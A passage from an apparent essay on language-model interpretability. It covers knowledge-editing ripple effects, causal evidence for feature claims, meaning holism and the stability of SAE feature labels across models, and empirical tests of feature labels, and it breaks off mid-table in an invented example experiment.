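In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) treat when steering effects add up as an open question. They note that the answer depends on the type of intervention. Edits to a model's stored facts do not combine well, but "task vectors", the differences between a model's weights before and after training on a task, do. They also cite Miller and colleagues (2026), who found that features interfered with one another less when a training penalty pushed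 them towards right angles. This suggests that some interference comes from how a network arranges its features, and that engineers can reduce it without first deciding what the features represent.

### Changing a single fact

Steering lasts only while someone applies it. Model editing changes the weights, so that a model which used to complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with one team will complete it with another. One method, ROME, makes a very simple change to a table of weights. In outline, the layer's output for an activation x changes by

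(k · x)u

where k is a direction that picks out the edited subject and u is the change that produces the new answer. If k · x is 1 for Messi and 0.2 for another footballer, the edit also shifts the output for the other player, by a fifth as much.

Until 2023, researchers mostly judged an edit by whether the model gave the new answer and whether facts about other subjects stayed the same. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, argued that some other facts *ought* to change, and called these changes ripple effects. One of their examples gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. They test such an edit in six ways:

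| Test | What should be true after the edit |
| --- | --- |
| Logical generalisation | Prince is also a sibling of Carminowe |
| Composition with the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Composition with another subject | The founder of Paisley Park Records has Carminowe as a sibling |
| Other names for the subject | Prince Roger Nelson has Carminowe as a sibling |
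| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince has the same mother as before |

The tests included only edits that had succeeded and questions that the model could answer beforehand. Even so, methods that change weights averaged only 38% to 66%. They did well when the tests used other names for the subject but poorly on most other tests. In GPT-2, facts about the subject that should have stayed the same did so in only 34% to 39% of cases. The edits therefore spread too little in some cases and too much in others. When a model failed a test, it usually gave a new wrong answer or no answer, rather than the old one.

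Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of editing the weights. For LLaMA, average accuracy was 29 points higher with this method than with ROME. On logical generalisation for well-known subjects, the score rose from 22% to 57%. The model could often draw the right inference when the fact was in the prompt, so the low scores after ROME are partly due to the editing method and are only weak evidence that the model stores its concepts separately.

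Later work distinguishes wanted ripples from unwanted ones. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) separates effects on other facts about the same subject from effects on seemingly unrelated facts that lie close by in the model's internal space. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) had already proposed that correlations in this space are the main source of unwanted effects. If so, an unwanted ripple resembles the effect on the other footballer, because it comes from an overlap between vehicles and does not require any link in meaning.

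It is still hard to make an edit also change the related facts that should change with it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran the same tests on models that fill in hidden tokens in any order instead of writing from left to right. One model scored 33% on logical generalisation and the other scored 50%. These scores come from small sets of successful edits, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

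### When should an edit spread?

Facts are evidence for one another. Suppose that 60% of people who attended one college are architects, but only 10% of those who attended another. If we think there is a 95% chance that Grace attended the first and a 5% chance that she attended the second, the probability that she is an architect is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.58. If we then learn something that makes the chances 5% for the first and 95% for the second, it falls to about 0.13. The meaning of "architect" hasn't changed. Atomists and holists alike can therefore expect a change in one belief to affect others.

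In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) tested whether models follow this kind of reasoning. They trained a small language model on 204 million tokens about an artificial world in which some properties make others more likely, such as education and occupation. They then edited single facts and compared the results with the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign.

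In cases where a second fact about the same subject should have changed, the model gave the edited fact correctly 100% of the time but the second fact only 1% of the time. Answers about other subjects hardly changed, with accuracy going from 91% to 90% on one kind of fact and staying at 98% on the other. Someone who checked only other subjects would conclude that the edit was almost perfectly local, and would miss that it was too local to update the second fact.

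The small model had not learned what words such as "and" and "not" mean, so larger models might do better. Hase and colleagues also point out that a failure could mean that the editing method is bad, that the model never had coherent beliefs, or that it is imitating the many people who wrote its training text rather than keeping one set of beliefs.

Deciding which facts should change is difficult. Hase and colleagues ask what a model should conclude if it learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and philosophers disagree about how to decide which is most likely. Edits to central beliefs are even harder to judge. Hase and colleagues cite Quine and Ullian's "web of beliefs", in which core beliefs are harder to give up than peripheral ones, but any belief can be revised. If an edit made a model believe that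 the moon is made of cheese, nobody could list all the other beliefs that should change too.

In the example of Prince, Cohen and colleagues expect his mother to stay the same when Carminowe is added as his sibling. But elsewhere they describe a rule that siblings have the same mother. If Carminowe's mother is someone else, the edit alone does not determine whether to change Prince's mother, change Carminowe's, or allow that the two are half-brothers.

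The two sets of experiments also test different kinds of connection. If one person is another's sibling, the reverse is also true, and this seems to be part of what "sibling" means. The link between a college and a career is a fact about the world. A molecularist could therefore take repeated failures on the first kind as evidence that the model lacks the concept *sibling*, and failures on the second as ignorance. Someone who rejects the analytic/synthetic distinction cannot distinguish the failures this way, and an atomist would treat both as failures of inference.

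### What causal evidence requires

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about a model's internals onto three rungs of a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A claim on the lowest rung might be that some activations predict refusal, where a model declines a request. A claim on the middle rung might be that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. The top rung concerns a single case, such as whether a different activation would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request that it obeyed. Evidence from one rung does not establish claims on a higher one.

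Steering belongs on the middle rung. It shows that a direction lets researchers control behaviour, but the direction may mix several concepts or rely on a shortcut that the model does not normally use. Before concluding that the model represents honesty, for example, Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that the direction works on other kinds of text, that its effects are specific, and ideally that interventions on it combine properly with the model's other computations. By this standard, the evidence for the Golden Gate Bridge feature is mixed. The feature affects replies about money, romance and pelicans, which shows that it works in many settings but also makes it hard to call its effect specific.

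In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that the wording of about half could suggest more than the evidence supported. Verbs such as "encodes" were a common cause, although the team accepts that some authors may use these words only by convention.

The precision an intervention needs also depends on its purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only the right group of dimensions, while editing a fact requires isolating an individual element. Steering could therefore succeed without separating related concepts. To find out whether a model separates sentiment from topic, researchers need cases in which one varies without the other, such as good and bad reviews of the same restaurant. For some pairs of concepts, no such cases exist. Nobody can gain a full sibling without their parents gaining a child, so an edit that changed only the first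 fact would make the model inconsistent rather than show that its concepts of sibling and parent are independent.

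## Can the same concept be identified in two different models?

Researchers often use the same label for features in different models. They may report that two models both have a feature for deception, or that a model's deception feature became weaker after further training. Both reports assume that two models, or two versions of a model, can share the same content, *deception*. If a feature's content depends on its relations to everything else in the model, it is hard to see how they could share it, because no two models have exactly the same relations.

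### The instability objection

Philosophers call this the instability objection to holism. *Meaning Holism* lists what would follow for people if every difference in belief made a difference in meaning. Two people couldn't disagree about whether dogs are good pets, because they would mean different things by "dog" and "pet". Nobody could change their mind about it either. Even a simple deduction could fail, since accepting a new conclusion would change the meanings of the words in the premises.

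The consequences for feature labels are similar. Suppose engineers train a model on a thousand new recipes. If every relation matters to a feature's content, the content of feature 3,450 has changed, even if its direction hasn't moved and it is still active on the same Arabic text. Anyone who said that the model's Arabic feature had become stronger would then be comparing two different contents. A safety team that had checked a label on one version of a model would have to check it again on the next one.

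A holist can avoid this by holding that many different sets of relations determine the same content. More often, holists reply that the contents only need to be similar. They then need a way to measure the similarity of contents in different systems, and philosophers were already debating in the 1990s whether neural networks could provide one.

### Churchland's spaces

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that concepts are positions in a space, a view known as state-space semantics. In his example, the dimensions are properties of faces, such as nose width, and faces that look alike lie close together. On this view, two people have similar concepts if the concepts occupy similar positions.

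Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, repeated three questions they had put to Churchland about the dimensions:

- How should we choose them? We could place apples in a space of colours, because typical apples are red, or place red in a space of fruits, because typical red is the red of apples.
- What gives them their own content? If their content came from their positions in another space, the same question would arise about that space. If *red* gets its content from causal links to red things, *dog* could get its content from dogs in the same way, and positions in a space would not be needed to explain it.
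- How can we compare spaces that have different dimensions? One person may think that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, while another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's concept of Nebraska then has a position on a dimension that the second person's space lacks.

The Nebraska case is a geometrical version of the instability objection. SAE dictionaries have the same problem, because their entries serve as labelled dimensions and even two SAEs trained on the same model can have mostly different entries.

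### Comparing networks by their distances

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, suggested a way to compare two spaces without matching their dimensions. They accepted that content depends on relations, and proposed that points in two networks represent the same thing just in case they have the same distances to the other points. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Give both networks the same inputs and record the activation for each.
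2. Within each network, calculate the distance between every pair of activations.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances.

Suppose network A has two units, and its activations are (−1, 0) for "salt", (1, 0) for "pepper" and (0, 4) for "piano". Network B has three units, and its activations for the same words, in the same order, are (0, −2, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (8, 0, 0).

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
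| --- | --- | --- |
| Salt and pepper | 2 | 4 |
| Salt and piano | 4.12 | 8.25 |
| Pepper and piano | 4.12 | 8.25 |

Every distance in B is twice the distance in A, so the correlation is 1, a perfect match. The networks' different numbers of units and B's larger distances don't affect this result.

Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network had 196,251 distances between pairs of samples. They encoded the samples in four ways, which they compared to the different senses of different species. Three encodings represented the light that each sample reflected, as 12 numbers, as 96 binary digits or as a pattern of overlapping curves. The fourth gave only a serial number, but this carried some information about the category because the samples were numbered in order of colour.

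Networks that used the same encoding but started from different random weights had correlations above 0.87. Networks that used different encodings of the light had correlations above 0.8, and correlations with the serial-number networks were somewhat lower. In a second experiment, networks with 3 to 10 hidden units (the units between input and output) had an average correlation of 0.93 if they shared an encoding. The correlation between networks trained on light readings and those trained on serial numbers was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell thought was most likely due to shorter training.

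The inputs were already similar, which makes the results above 0.8 less impressive. Two of the light encodings had a correlation of nearly 1 with each other, and the binary one had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. The networks agreed least in the harder test, which used serial numbers that were almost uncorrelated with the other inputs. Every network also learned the same five categories. The experiments therefore show that networks with different units and inputs can be compared, and that they often arrange colours alike when they learn the same classification.

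The colour experiments do not show what happens when systems learn different things, because all the networks learned from the same set of colour samples. People with different histories have different background beliefs about the same subject, which Fodor and Lepore call the collateral information problem. Calvo Garzón (2003), in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, argues that Churchland's supporters cannot use these experiments to answer it.

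### Similar activations and similar contents

Churchland welcomed Laakso and Cottrell's method as a decisive answer to his critics. Fodor and Lepore replied that he had confused two kinds of space. In a neural space, each dimension is the activity of one neuron, while in a semantic space each dimension is a property, such as hardness. Finding similar arrangements of neural activity amounts to finding similar contents only if similar activity goes with similar content, and they thought Churchland had given no argument that it does.

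Two of their examples show how the connection might fail. In the first, two people agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one also thinks rocks are more alive than turtles and as abstract as numbers. Their concepts of a rock match on the shared dimensions but seem quite different overall. In the second, a pattern of activity in a group of neurons has the function of making an animal flee. If we put the same neurons into a larger brain, with their connections to one another intact, the pattern may have a different function or none.

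The rock example counts against Churchland's suggestion that one person's space could fit inside another's. It is weaker against Laakso and Cottrell's measure, which could detect the difference if the inputs included turtles and numbers. The larger-brain example is harder to answer, because the later layers of two language models could use the same arrangement of activations for different purposes, and distances measured in one layer would not reveal this. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues raise a related concern about representational similarity analysis, a widely used method that also compares systems by how similarly each responds to different inputs. They show how it can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about the mechanisms in complex systems.

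Fodor and Lepore also argued that similar contents could not replace shared contents, even if we could measure the similarity. "Nixon is dead" is true if Nixon is dead, but not if he is lying in a coma on his deathbed, although that is similar to being dead. Explanations of behaviour have the same problem. If someone wants a diamond and believes that a certain shop sells diamonds, we can predict that they will visit the shop. If they know that the shop sells imitation diamonds, the prediction fails, even though manufacturers make the imitations as similar to diamonds as they can. Things that are merely similar are alike in some respects and not others, and it can matter which respects they share.

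Small changes to a feature can also add up over successive versions of a model. Suppose that each update turns a feature's direction by 10 degrees, always the same way. Each new direction has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the previous one, so a team that compares only successive versions will keep the feature's label every time. After nine updates, the direction is at right angles to the original. The team could catch this by comparing each version with the first, but would still have to decide how much change to allow.

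These arguments are stronger against a general theory of meaning than against the everyday use of feature labels. A monitor for lies can work despite some difference between one model's feature and another's. Its designers need to specify how the features must be similar, such as being active on deliberate falsehoods but not on honest mistakes, and a single similarity score doesn't specify that.

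### Comparing words by their neighbours

Grindrod and colleagues respond that the dimensions of a language model need not have content. A count model's dimensions are only counts, and a neural network's usually have no interpretation. So nobody has to say which properties are basic. The number of dimensions still affects the result, but they treat choosing that number as a practical matter, which researchers can settle by testing how well different models perform.

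Researchers can compare two spaces by looking at each word's nearest neighbours. This works even if the spaces have different coordinates or different numbers of dimensions. In 2016, Hamilton and colleagues used neighbours in a similar way to compare word models built from texts of different periods. They checked their method on words whose history was known, such as "awful", which once meant roughly "impressive".

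Grindrod and colleagues tested the stability of neighbours by adding text to two collections and building a new model each time. The first was Stein's *The Making of Americans*, with about 522,000 words, to which they added a short story by Ernest Hemingway with just under 1,500. For the larger test, they trained Word2vec on 143 million words from Wikipedia, then trained it again with the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy included, which added another 21 million. They published the nearest neighbours of four words:

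| Word | Text added | Neighbours on both lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| glass | Hemingway's story | 0 of 9 |
| know | Hemingway's story | 9 of 9, in the same order |
| atomism | Encyclopedia | 7 of 10 |
| can | Encyclopedia | 10 of 10, with the last two in reverse order |

Stein used "glass" twice and Hemingway used it five times, in a story set in a café, so its neighbours changed from words such as "chandeliers" and "prisms" to words such as "saucer" and "waiter". Stein used "know" 1,405 times and Hemingway used it three times, but its neighbours stayed the same. Its similarity to "understand" went from 0.95231 to 0.95284, and its other similarities changed by equally small amounts. If meaning depended on exact distances, even these small changes would have changed the meaning of "know". Grindrod and colleagues conclude that meaning is stable enough for communication, and that a good theory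 should reflect the changes that do occur, as with "glass".

This is a reasonable answer to the claim that any change alters everything, but the test is small. Word2vec gives different results when it is trained twice on the same text, and the comparison does not include a repeat run on the Wikipedia articles alone, so it is unclear how much of the change in "atomism" came from adding the encyclopedia. Because both versions learned from the same Wikipedia articles, the test is also more like comparing one model before and after further training than comparing models trained on different text.

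A critic could also ask how many neighbours two words must share. Grindrod and colleagues suggest that communication may succeed by degrees. Suppose a guest says he likes peas, and the cook serves marrowfat peas, which he doesn't like. They have understood "peas" slightly differently, but they notice the difference only because of the dinner. Alternatively, one could find the acceptable difference by observing when people complain of being misunderstood.

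Comparing neighbour lists avoids a circularity that *Meaning Holism* describes. If we say that two people mean something similar by "cat" because both believe that cats are mammals, we assume that they mean the same by "mammal", which a holist can't take for granted. Two neighbour lists can share the word "saucer" whatever it means in either model, because the spelling is the same.

SAE features have no spelling that a researcher could use to match them across models. If a researcher matches two features because each lies near a feature labelled "saucer", the match assumes that both labels are right and mean the same thing. The researcher could instead match features that are active on the same text, but that relies on what causes the features to activate, which is the kind of evidence that atomists use.

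### Giving a concept several meanings

The philosopher Eric Lormand tried to make holism stable by giving each concept many meanings, each of which is a rough test for applying the concept. A boy named Larry might count something as a bird if it is a feathered flying animal, if his mother calls it a bird, or if it is similar enough to certain birds he has seen. His brother Moe uses only the second test. On Lormand's account, the boys can still agree that Tweetie is a bird, because their concepts share one meaning.

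Margolis and Laurence (1998), in *Multiple Meanings and the Stability of Content*, object that the tests are themselves made of concepts. Suppose Larry learns something new about feathers. This changes his concept of a feather, and so the meanings of "feathered flying animal" and "bird". Because he believes that birds are animals, the meaning of "animal" changes too, followed by those of "human" and "mother". This changes the test of what his mother calls a bird, so Larry and Moe no longer share it.

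They also point out that two concepts can share some meanings without being the same concept. If Larry wrongly thinks that birds croak and that Susie is afraid of them, his concept of a bird may share more tests with Moe's concept of a frog than with Moe's concept of a bird.

Lormand suggested that some tests could consist of basic concepts whose content does not depend on other concepts, and that a concept's list of meanings could also include the things it refers to. Margolis and Laurence reply that any stability gained this way comes from the part of the theory that isn't holistic. The same is true of features. A researcher could describe a feature by several tests, such as "active on the word 'salt'" and "makes the word 'pepper' more likely". These tests mention only words, so learning about feathers would not change what they mean. But they describe the feature's causes and effects,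 which leaves open what it represents.

### Do current models arrange things alike?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that the name refers to the idea that images, texts and other data all reflect one underlying reality, so models trained on any of them should come to represent its structure. Huh and colleagues measured whether models place the same items close together, and found closer agreement among more capable models. If true, the hypothesis helps holists, because the relations in different models would become more alike as the models improved.

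Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. First, the score for unrelated activations depends on how many dimensions the models have. Second, when every layer of one model is compared with every layer of the other and only the best match is reported, models with more layers have more chances of a high score. For example, if each pair of unrelated layers had a 0.1% chance of a high score and the comparisons were independent, two 12-layer models (144 comparisons) would have about a 13% chance of at least one high score, and two 48-layer models (2,304 comparisons) would have about a 90% chance.

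To correct for both, they compared each score with scores from randomly paired inputs. After this correction, most of the growth in measures of overall geometry disappeared, but measures of neighbours still showed agreement that grew with model size. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that, in these results, the models agreed increasingly on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart they were. For example, "pepper" might be the nearest neighbour of "salt" in two models, at 2 units away in each, while "piano" is 4 units from "salt" in one model and 40 in the other.

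Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction itself can remove the growth in overall similarity, because of how it treats the best match over many layers. They conclude that the question of whether models converge in their overall geometry is still open.

For now, the evidence favours comparing neighbours over Laakso and Cottrell's method of comparing all distances. A holist who thinks content depends on every distance has little assurance that two models share any contents. A holist who thinks content depends only on nearby items has better evidence that they do, but this view is somewhat closer to molecularism.

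Similar arrangements may still have little to do with shared concepts. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, and attributes much of the similarity between models to their shared architecture. Untrained models have not learned any concepts, so their greater similarity strongly supports Fodor and Lepore's distinction between similar activity and similar content. Among trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input and was greatest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed.

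*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues more generally that without an account of what determines a representation's content, researchers may mistake accidental correlations for shared representations. It connects this with the disjunction problem. If two models had features that were active on exactly the same tokens, this would not settle what either feature represents. The paper suggests that a better version of the Platonic hypothesis would examine how models use their representations in tasks. According to The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, researchers who compare brains and AI models also have many competing measures of similarity but no agreed account of what makes two systems alike.

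In 2024, Lan and colleagues extended the comparison to the SAE feature spaces of different language models, which again requires a way to pair the features. *SharedSAE* (2026) instead proposes one dictionary for several language models. If such a dictionary could reconstruct each model's activations well, researchers could use one list of features for all of them. They would still need to check that a feature has similar effects in each model before giving it the same label.

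### Telling salt from pepper

Suppose network A has "salt" at (−1, 0), "pepper" at (1, 0) and "piano" at (0, 4). Another network has activations at the same three points, but we don't know which inputs produced them. We can't use distances to tell which of its points matches A's "salt" and which matches A's "pepper", because both are equally far from "piano" and swapping them leaves every distance unchanged. Comparing neighbours doesn't help either, since "salt" and "pepper" are each other's nearest neighbours.

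More relations might show which matching is correct. If both networks also have a point for "sea" at (−3, 1), 2.24 units from "salt" and 4.12 from "pepper", the correct matching still gives a correlation of 1, but exchanging "salt" and "pepper" lowers it to 0.36. With enough points, an arrangement is unlikely to be perfectly symmetrical, so a holist can often find the right match from relations alone.

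A high overall score does not guarantee that each label is right, though. Among 627 points, swapping the labels of two points affects at most 1,250 of the 196,251 distances, or about 0.6%. If the two points are close together, as "salt" and "pepper" probably are, those distances will change very little. A researcher who relied on the overall score could swap the two labels without noticing.

The simplest solution is to check which word produces each point. Laakso and Cottrell did this from the start by labelling each activation with the input that produced it. But then Fodor and Lepore's question about the dimensions arises again: if a causal link is needed to tell salt from pepper, why shouldn't that link fix the content by itself?

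Some holists divide a word's meaning into two parts, what it refers to and its role. *Meaning Holism* reports Fodor and Lepore's objection that nothing seems to hold the parts together, so a word could have the role of "water" and refer to the number four. A model could show a milder version of this split. If someone swapped "salt" and "pepper" throughout a model's training text and trained a second model on the result, the second model's feature for the word "salt" would have the relations that the "pepper" feature has in the first. Matching the two models' features by the word that activates them would pair "salt" with "salt", while matching them by their relations would pair "salt" with "pepper".

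A holist would label the second model's "salt" feature "pepper", as a translator would if a language used the word "salt" for pepper. An atomist who thinks features represent only words would keep the label "salt". But an atomist who thinks features can represent substances might agree with the holist, because the people who wrote those passages were writing about pepper. This atomist and the holist would still disagree about whether the feature's relations make the label correct or are only evidence for it.

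## Tests that each view calls for

A researcher who labels a feature "salt" commits to some predictions, and which ones matter depends on the theory of content. Tools for testing these predictions already exist, although few researchers designed them with theories of content in mind.

### Does the label predict what activates the feature?

A label based on a feature's strongest examples will naturally fit those examples, so a fair test needs new texts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* measures how much a label helps someone predict a feature's activity, compared with guessing. We can call this prediction lift:

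P(e) = E[s(p_e(z), y(z))] − E[s(p₀(z), y(z))]

Here z is a new text and y(z) is the feature's actual activity on it. The prediction p_e(z) uses the label e, while p₀(z) is an uninformed guess. The function s gives higher scores to better predictions, and E is the average over all the new texts.

Suppose 50 of 100 new passages activate a feature, and someone who knows its label sorts 90 of the 100 correctly. Guessing would get 50 right, so the label adds 40 points. If only one passage activated the feature, guessing "inactive" every time would get 99 right, and even a perfect label could add only one point. The paper's example is a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but is active on only about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample would probably mention neither, so a label that left out Los Angeles would seem perfect.

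To avoid this problem, the researchers gave a language model the label and three new examples, one each with low, medium and high activation, and asked it to rank them by activation. A random guess among the six possible orders is right 17% of the time. They checked the method on 80 artificial features by comparing each correct label with one that swapped the high and medium cases. Ranking favoured the correct label for all 80 features, compared with 67 for predicting activation on a fixed scale and at most 22 for asking only whether the feature was active. Medium activations matter to an atomist because a label that fits only the strongest activations may be too narrow.

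The researchers then tested more than 600 SAEs, mostly for small language models. The ranking was exactly right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that contributed most to activations and 64.1% of the time for the rest, a lift of about 45 and 47 points over random guessing. The labels were therefore informative, but slightly less so for these top features. Some of the errors may come from the method, since a small language model wrote each label in at most 15 words and then judged the rankings. The researchers also caution that positive lift does not prove that a feature stands for only one concept.

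A feature can also stay inactive on texts that fit its label. Tian, Tian and Hu tested for this without labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the feature. Most features in a large SAE for Gemma 2 2B did well. But among 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for interpretability, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

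The failures do not seem to come from new texts that match the originals poorly. People who compared the two without knowing which was which judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it. But the results may not hold for the whole dictionary. Tian and colleagues excluded about 79% of the features they sampled because those features were too rare or stopped responding when the passages were shortened. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew.

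Testing for near misses requires a separate set of texts. For "salt", these could include passages about sugar, the SALT arms talks, and the "salt" that programmers add to a password before scrambling it. Other passages should describe the substance without using the word, for example as "sodium chloride" or through the taste of seawater. A feature that responds to the arms talks but not to sodium chloride probably tracks the word. For an atomist of Fodor's kind, even a perfect score would not be enough, because only cutting connections could distinguish the two invented networks that responded identically to Arabic and Hebrew.

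### Fodor's criteria as unit tests

Programmers use "unit test" for a small check on one part of a program. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, turned some of Fodor's requirements for concepts into tests of this kind. They used pictures from 18 classes with invented names. Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of outline. A "dax", for example, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges. They ran four tests on five image models:

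| Test | What the researchers did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grounded | Changed one attribute of a picture and checked that the answer changed to match | Passed, with about 98% accuracy |
| Same type in every context | Trained a probe for an attribute on some classes and tried it on others | Largely passed, with about 75% accuracy in the harder version |
| Modular | Removed one attribute from the activation and checked that probes could still find the others | Largely passed |
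| Causal | Removed one attribute and checked that the answers no longer depended on it | Failed in all five models |

In the causal test, removing the layout should have left the system unable to tell a horizontal class from a vertical one. The probes could no longer detect the layout, but the system still distinguished layouts in its answers far better than chance. It must therefore have relied at least partly on information that the probes had not used.

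Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a model might represent "horizontal oval" as a single item alongside "horizontal" and "oval", and that the answers might depend on that single item. Their method may also have removed too little, because it took only one direction out of the model's final activation and could remove only information that a linear probe can read. When they removed more directions, accuracy fell for every attribute, including those they had meant to keep. The answers came from another linear classifier that they had trained on the activations, so the test is weaker evidence of how the models use the information in their own later layers.

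Lovering and Pavlick also looked for the missing causal link in earlier layers. Probes could identify shapes and layouts in earlier layers than whole classes, as we would expect if the models build classes from parts. But a model that seemed to mistake an oval for a rectangle did not reliably choose the class with rectangles. They leave open whether this mismatch comes from the networks or from the tools used to study them.

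Passing the modularity test is weak evidence against holism. The pictures included every combination of layout, shape and outline, so there was little reason for the models to connect one attribute with another. When the researchers trained their tools on fewer classes, removing "vertical" sometimes also damaged "oval". They count such damage against a model because they adopt Fodor's assumptions, and they note that philosophers disagree about whether concepts should be separable.

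Later work in this line has moved away from Fodor's criteria. *Representation in large language models* proposes four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent something:

- The state carries information about the thing.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables reliable behaviour that concerns the thing.
- The state plays a part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

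A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but someone who can only use it to soak up spilled milk can't exploit that information. The image models clearly met the information condition, but because they failed the causal test, it is unclear whether they met the last condition. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that language models use several different mechanisms in parallel. If so, a model could keep giving the right answers after researchers remove a representation that it normally uses, and a failed causal test would be weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the representation.

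### Testing a group as a unit

A molecularist has to identify the relevant group of features before testing it, because researchers who chose the group after seeing the results could save almost any hypothesis by adding another feature. Lovering and Pavlick chose their group in advance and removed all three layouts together rather than one at a time.

SAE features that are rarely active together can still have similar directions and effects, so checking for co-activation isn't enough. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes two features in an SAE for Pythia 160M, one active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In one sample of text, they were active 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Their decoder directions nevertheless had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction to activations where neither feature was active raised the score of the same word by a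 similar amount, and the overall effects of the two directions had a similarity of 0.94.

Someone who labelled these features separately would report two findings, although the model's later layers receive much the same signal from both. The researchers call this feature sharding. They present only one such pair in detail, but near-duplicates were common among the features that contributed most to activations. In the median SAE, those features had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature. Sharding gives even an atomist a reason to test features in groups, because the two features might be two vehicles for one content.

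For the salt feature, a molecularist might choose a group that includes features for pepper, sugar and vinegar, since cooks use all of them as seasonings. Researchers could remove all four features and measure how much worse the model became at answering questions about seasoning. They would compare this with the effect of removing four unrelated, equally active features, and check that the model still answered questions about other subjects as well as before. They could also change one feature in the group and test whether the others change as expected from the proposed relations. Positive results would show that the features work together causally, but would not establish that they determine one another's content.

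### Measuring a pattern of relations

A holist needs to compare a feature's relations across contexts, stages of training and models. The comparison should measure how closely the patterns of relations match, since no two are likely to be identical. Researchers can compare distances and nearest neighbours, and also circuits, which include causal links.

In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 real concepts invented names so that models could not already know facts about them. They then trained models on facts about each concept, such as what it can do. For each concept, they looked for a circuit of connections that preserved at least 70% of the model's performance on those facts.

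The comparison between circuits used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If one circuit has 40 connections, another has 50 and they share 30, then 60 appear in at least one of them, and the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. Circuits for closely related concepts overlapped more consistently than those for weakly related ones.

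Earlier learning also affected later circuits. Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on one kind of knowledge, such as which categories things belong to, and then on another, such as synonyms and antonyms. They compared the circuit that formed for the second kind with the one that formed for it when the model had learned biographies first. Across 20 ordered pairs, earlier training helped most when the two circuits were least alike, with a rank correlation of −0.76. A holist would expect what a model already knows to shape how it handles new material, but an atomist can accept the result as a fact about how the model learned.

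A similarity score needs a baseline because further training changes a model even when the subject matter stays the same. Suppose two copies trained on the same text in different orders have circuits for salt with a similarity of 0.8. A score of 0.78 after new training would be little evidence that the relations had changed, but a score of 0.5 would be good evidence. Averages can also hide differences between contexts, so it would help to report separate scores for salt in recipes, in chemistry and on icy roads.

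A holist who wants to judge an English label also needs to compare the model with people. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) makes a start on this comparison. It gives a model a description of a concept, has it predict the matching word, and tests whether the resulting representations can predict people's judgments.

### Retraining a model around the salt feature

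The following experiment and its numbers are invented. Researchers find a feature labelled "salt" and make three copies of the model. They train one copy on facts about pepper, another on facts about air conditioning, and the third, a control, on more of the original text. They also continue training the same SAE on each copy's activations, so that each feature keeps its index number but its direction can change. Training a new SAE from scratch would make it hard to distinguish changes in the model from the effects of a new random seed.

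The researchers measure what activates the feature, which features are its nearest neighbours, and how the feature affects the output. They have to measure the effect by altering the feature, because it can't be inferred from what activates the feature. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved that, in general, two models can give the same outputs on all the observed texts and still respond differently when someone alters a feature.

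Guo and colleagues also tested real models. In one example, chosen as an illustration, Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that ranked first by statistical association barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the one that ranked 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, they also tried to predict whether switching off a feature would raise or lower the model's score for the answer. Predictions based on correlations with the output were right in 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 91% to 97% for predictions based on how the output responds to a tiny change in the feature's activation.

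For the salt feature, suppose the measurements are as follows:

| Invented measurement | Before | Control | Pepper | Air conditioning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
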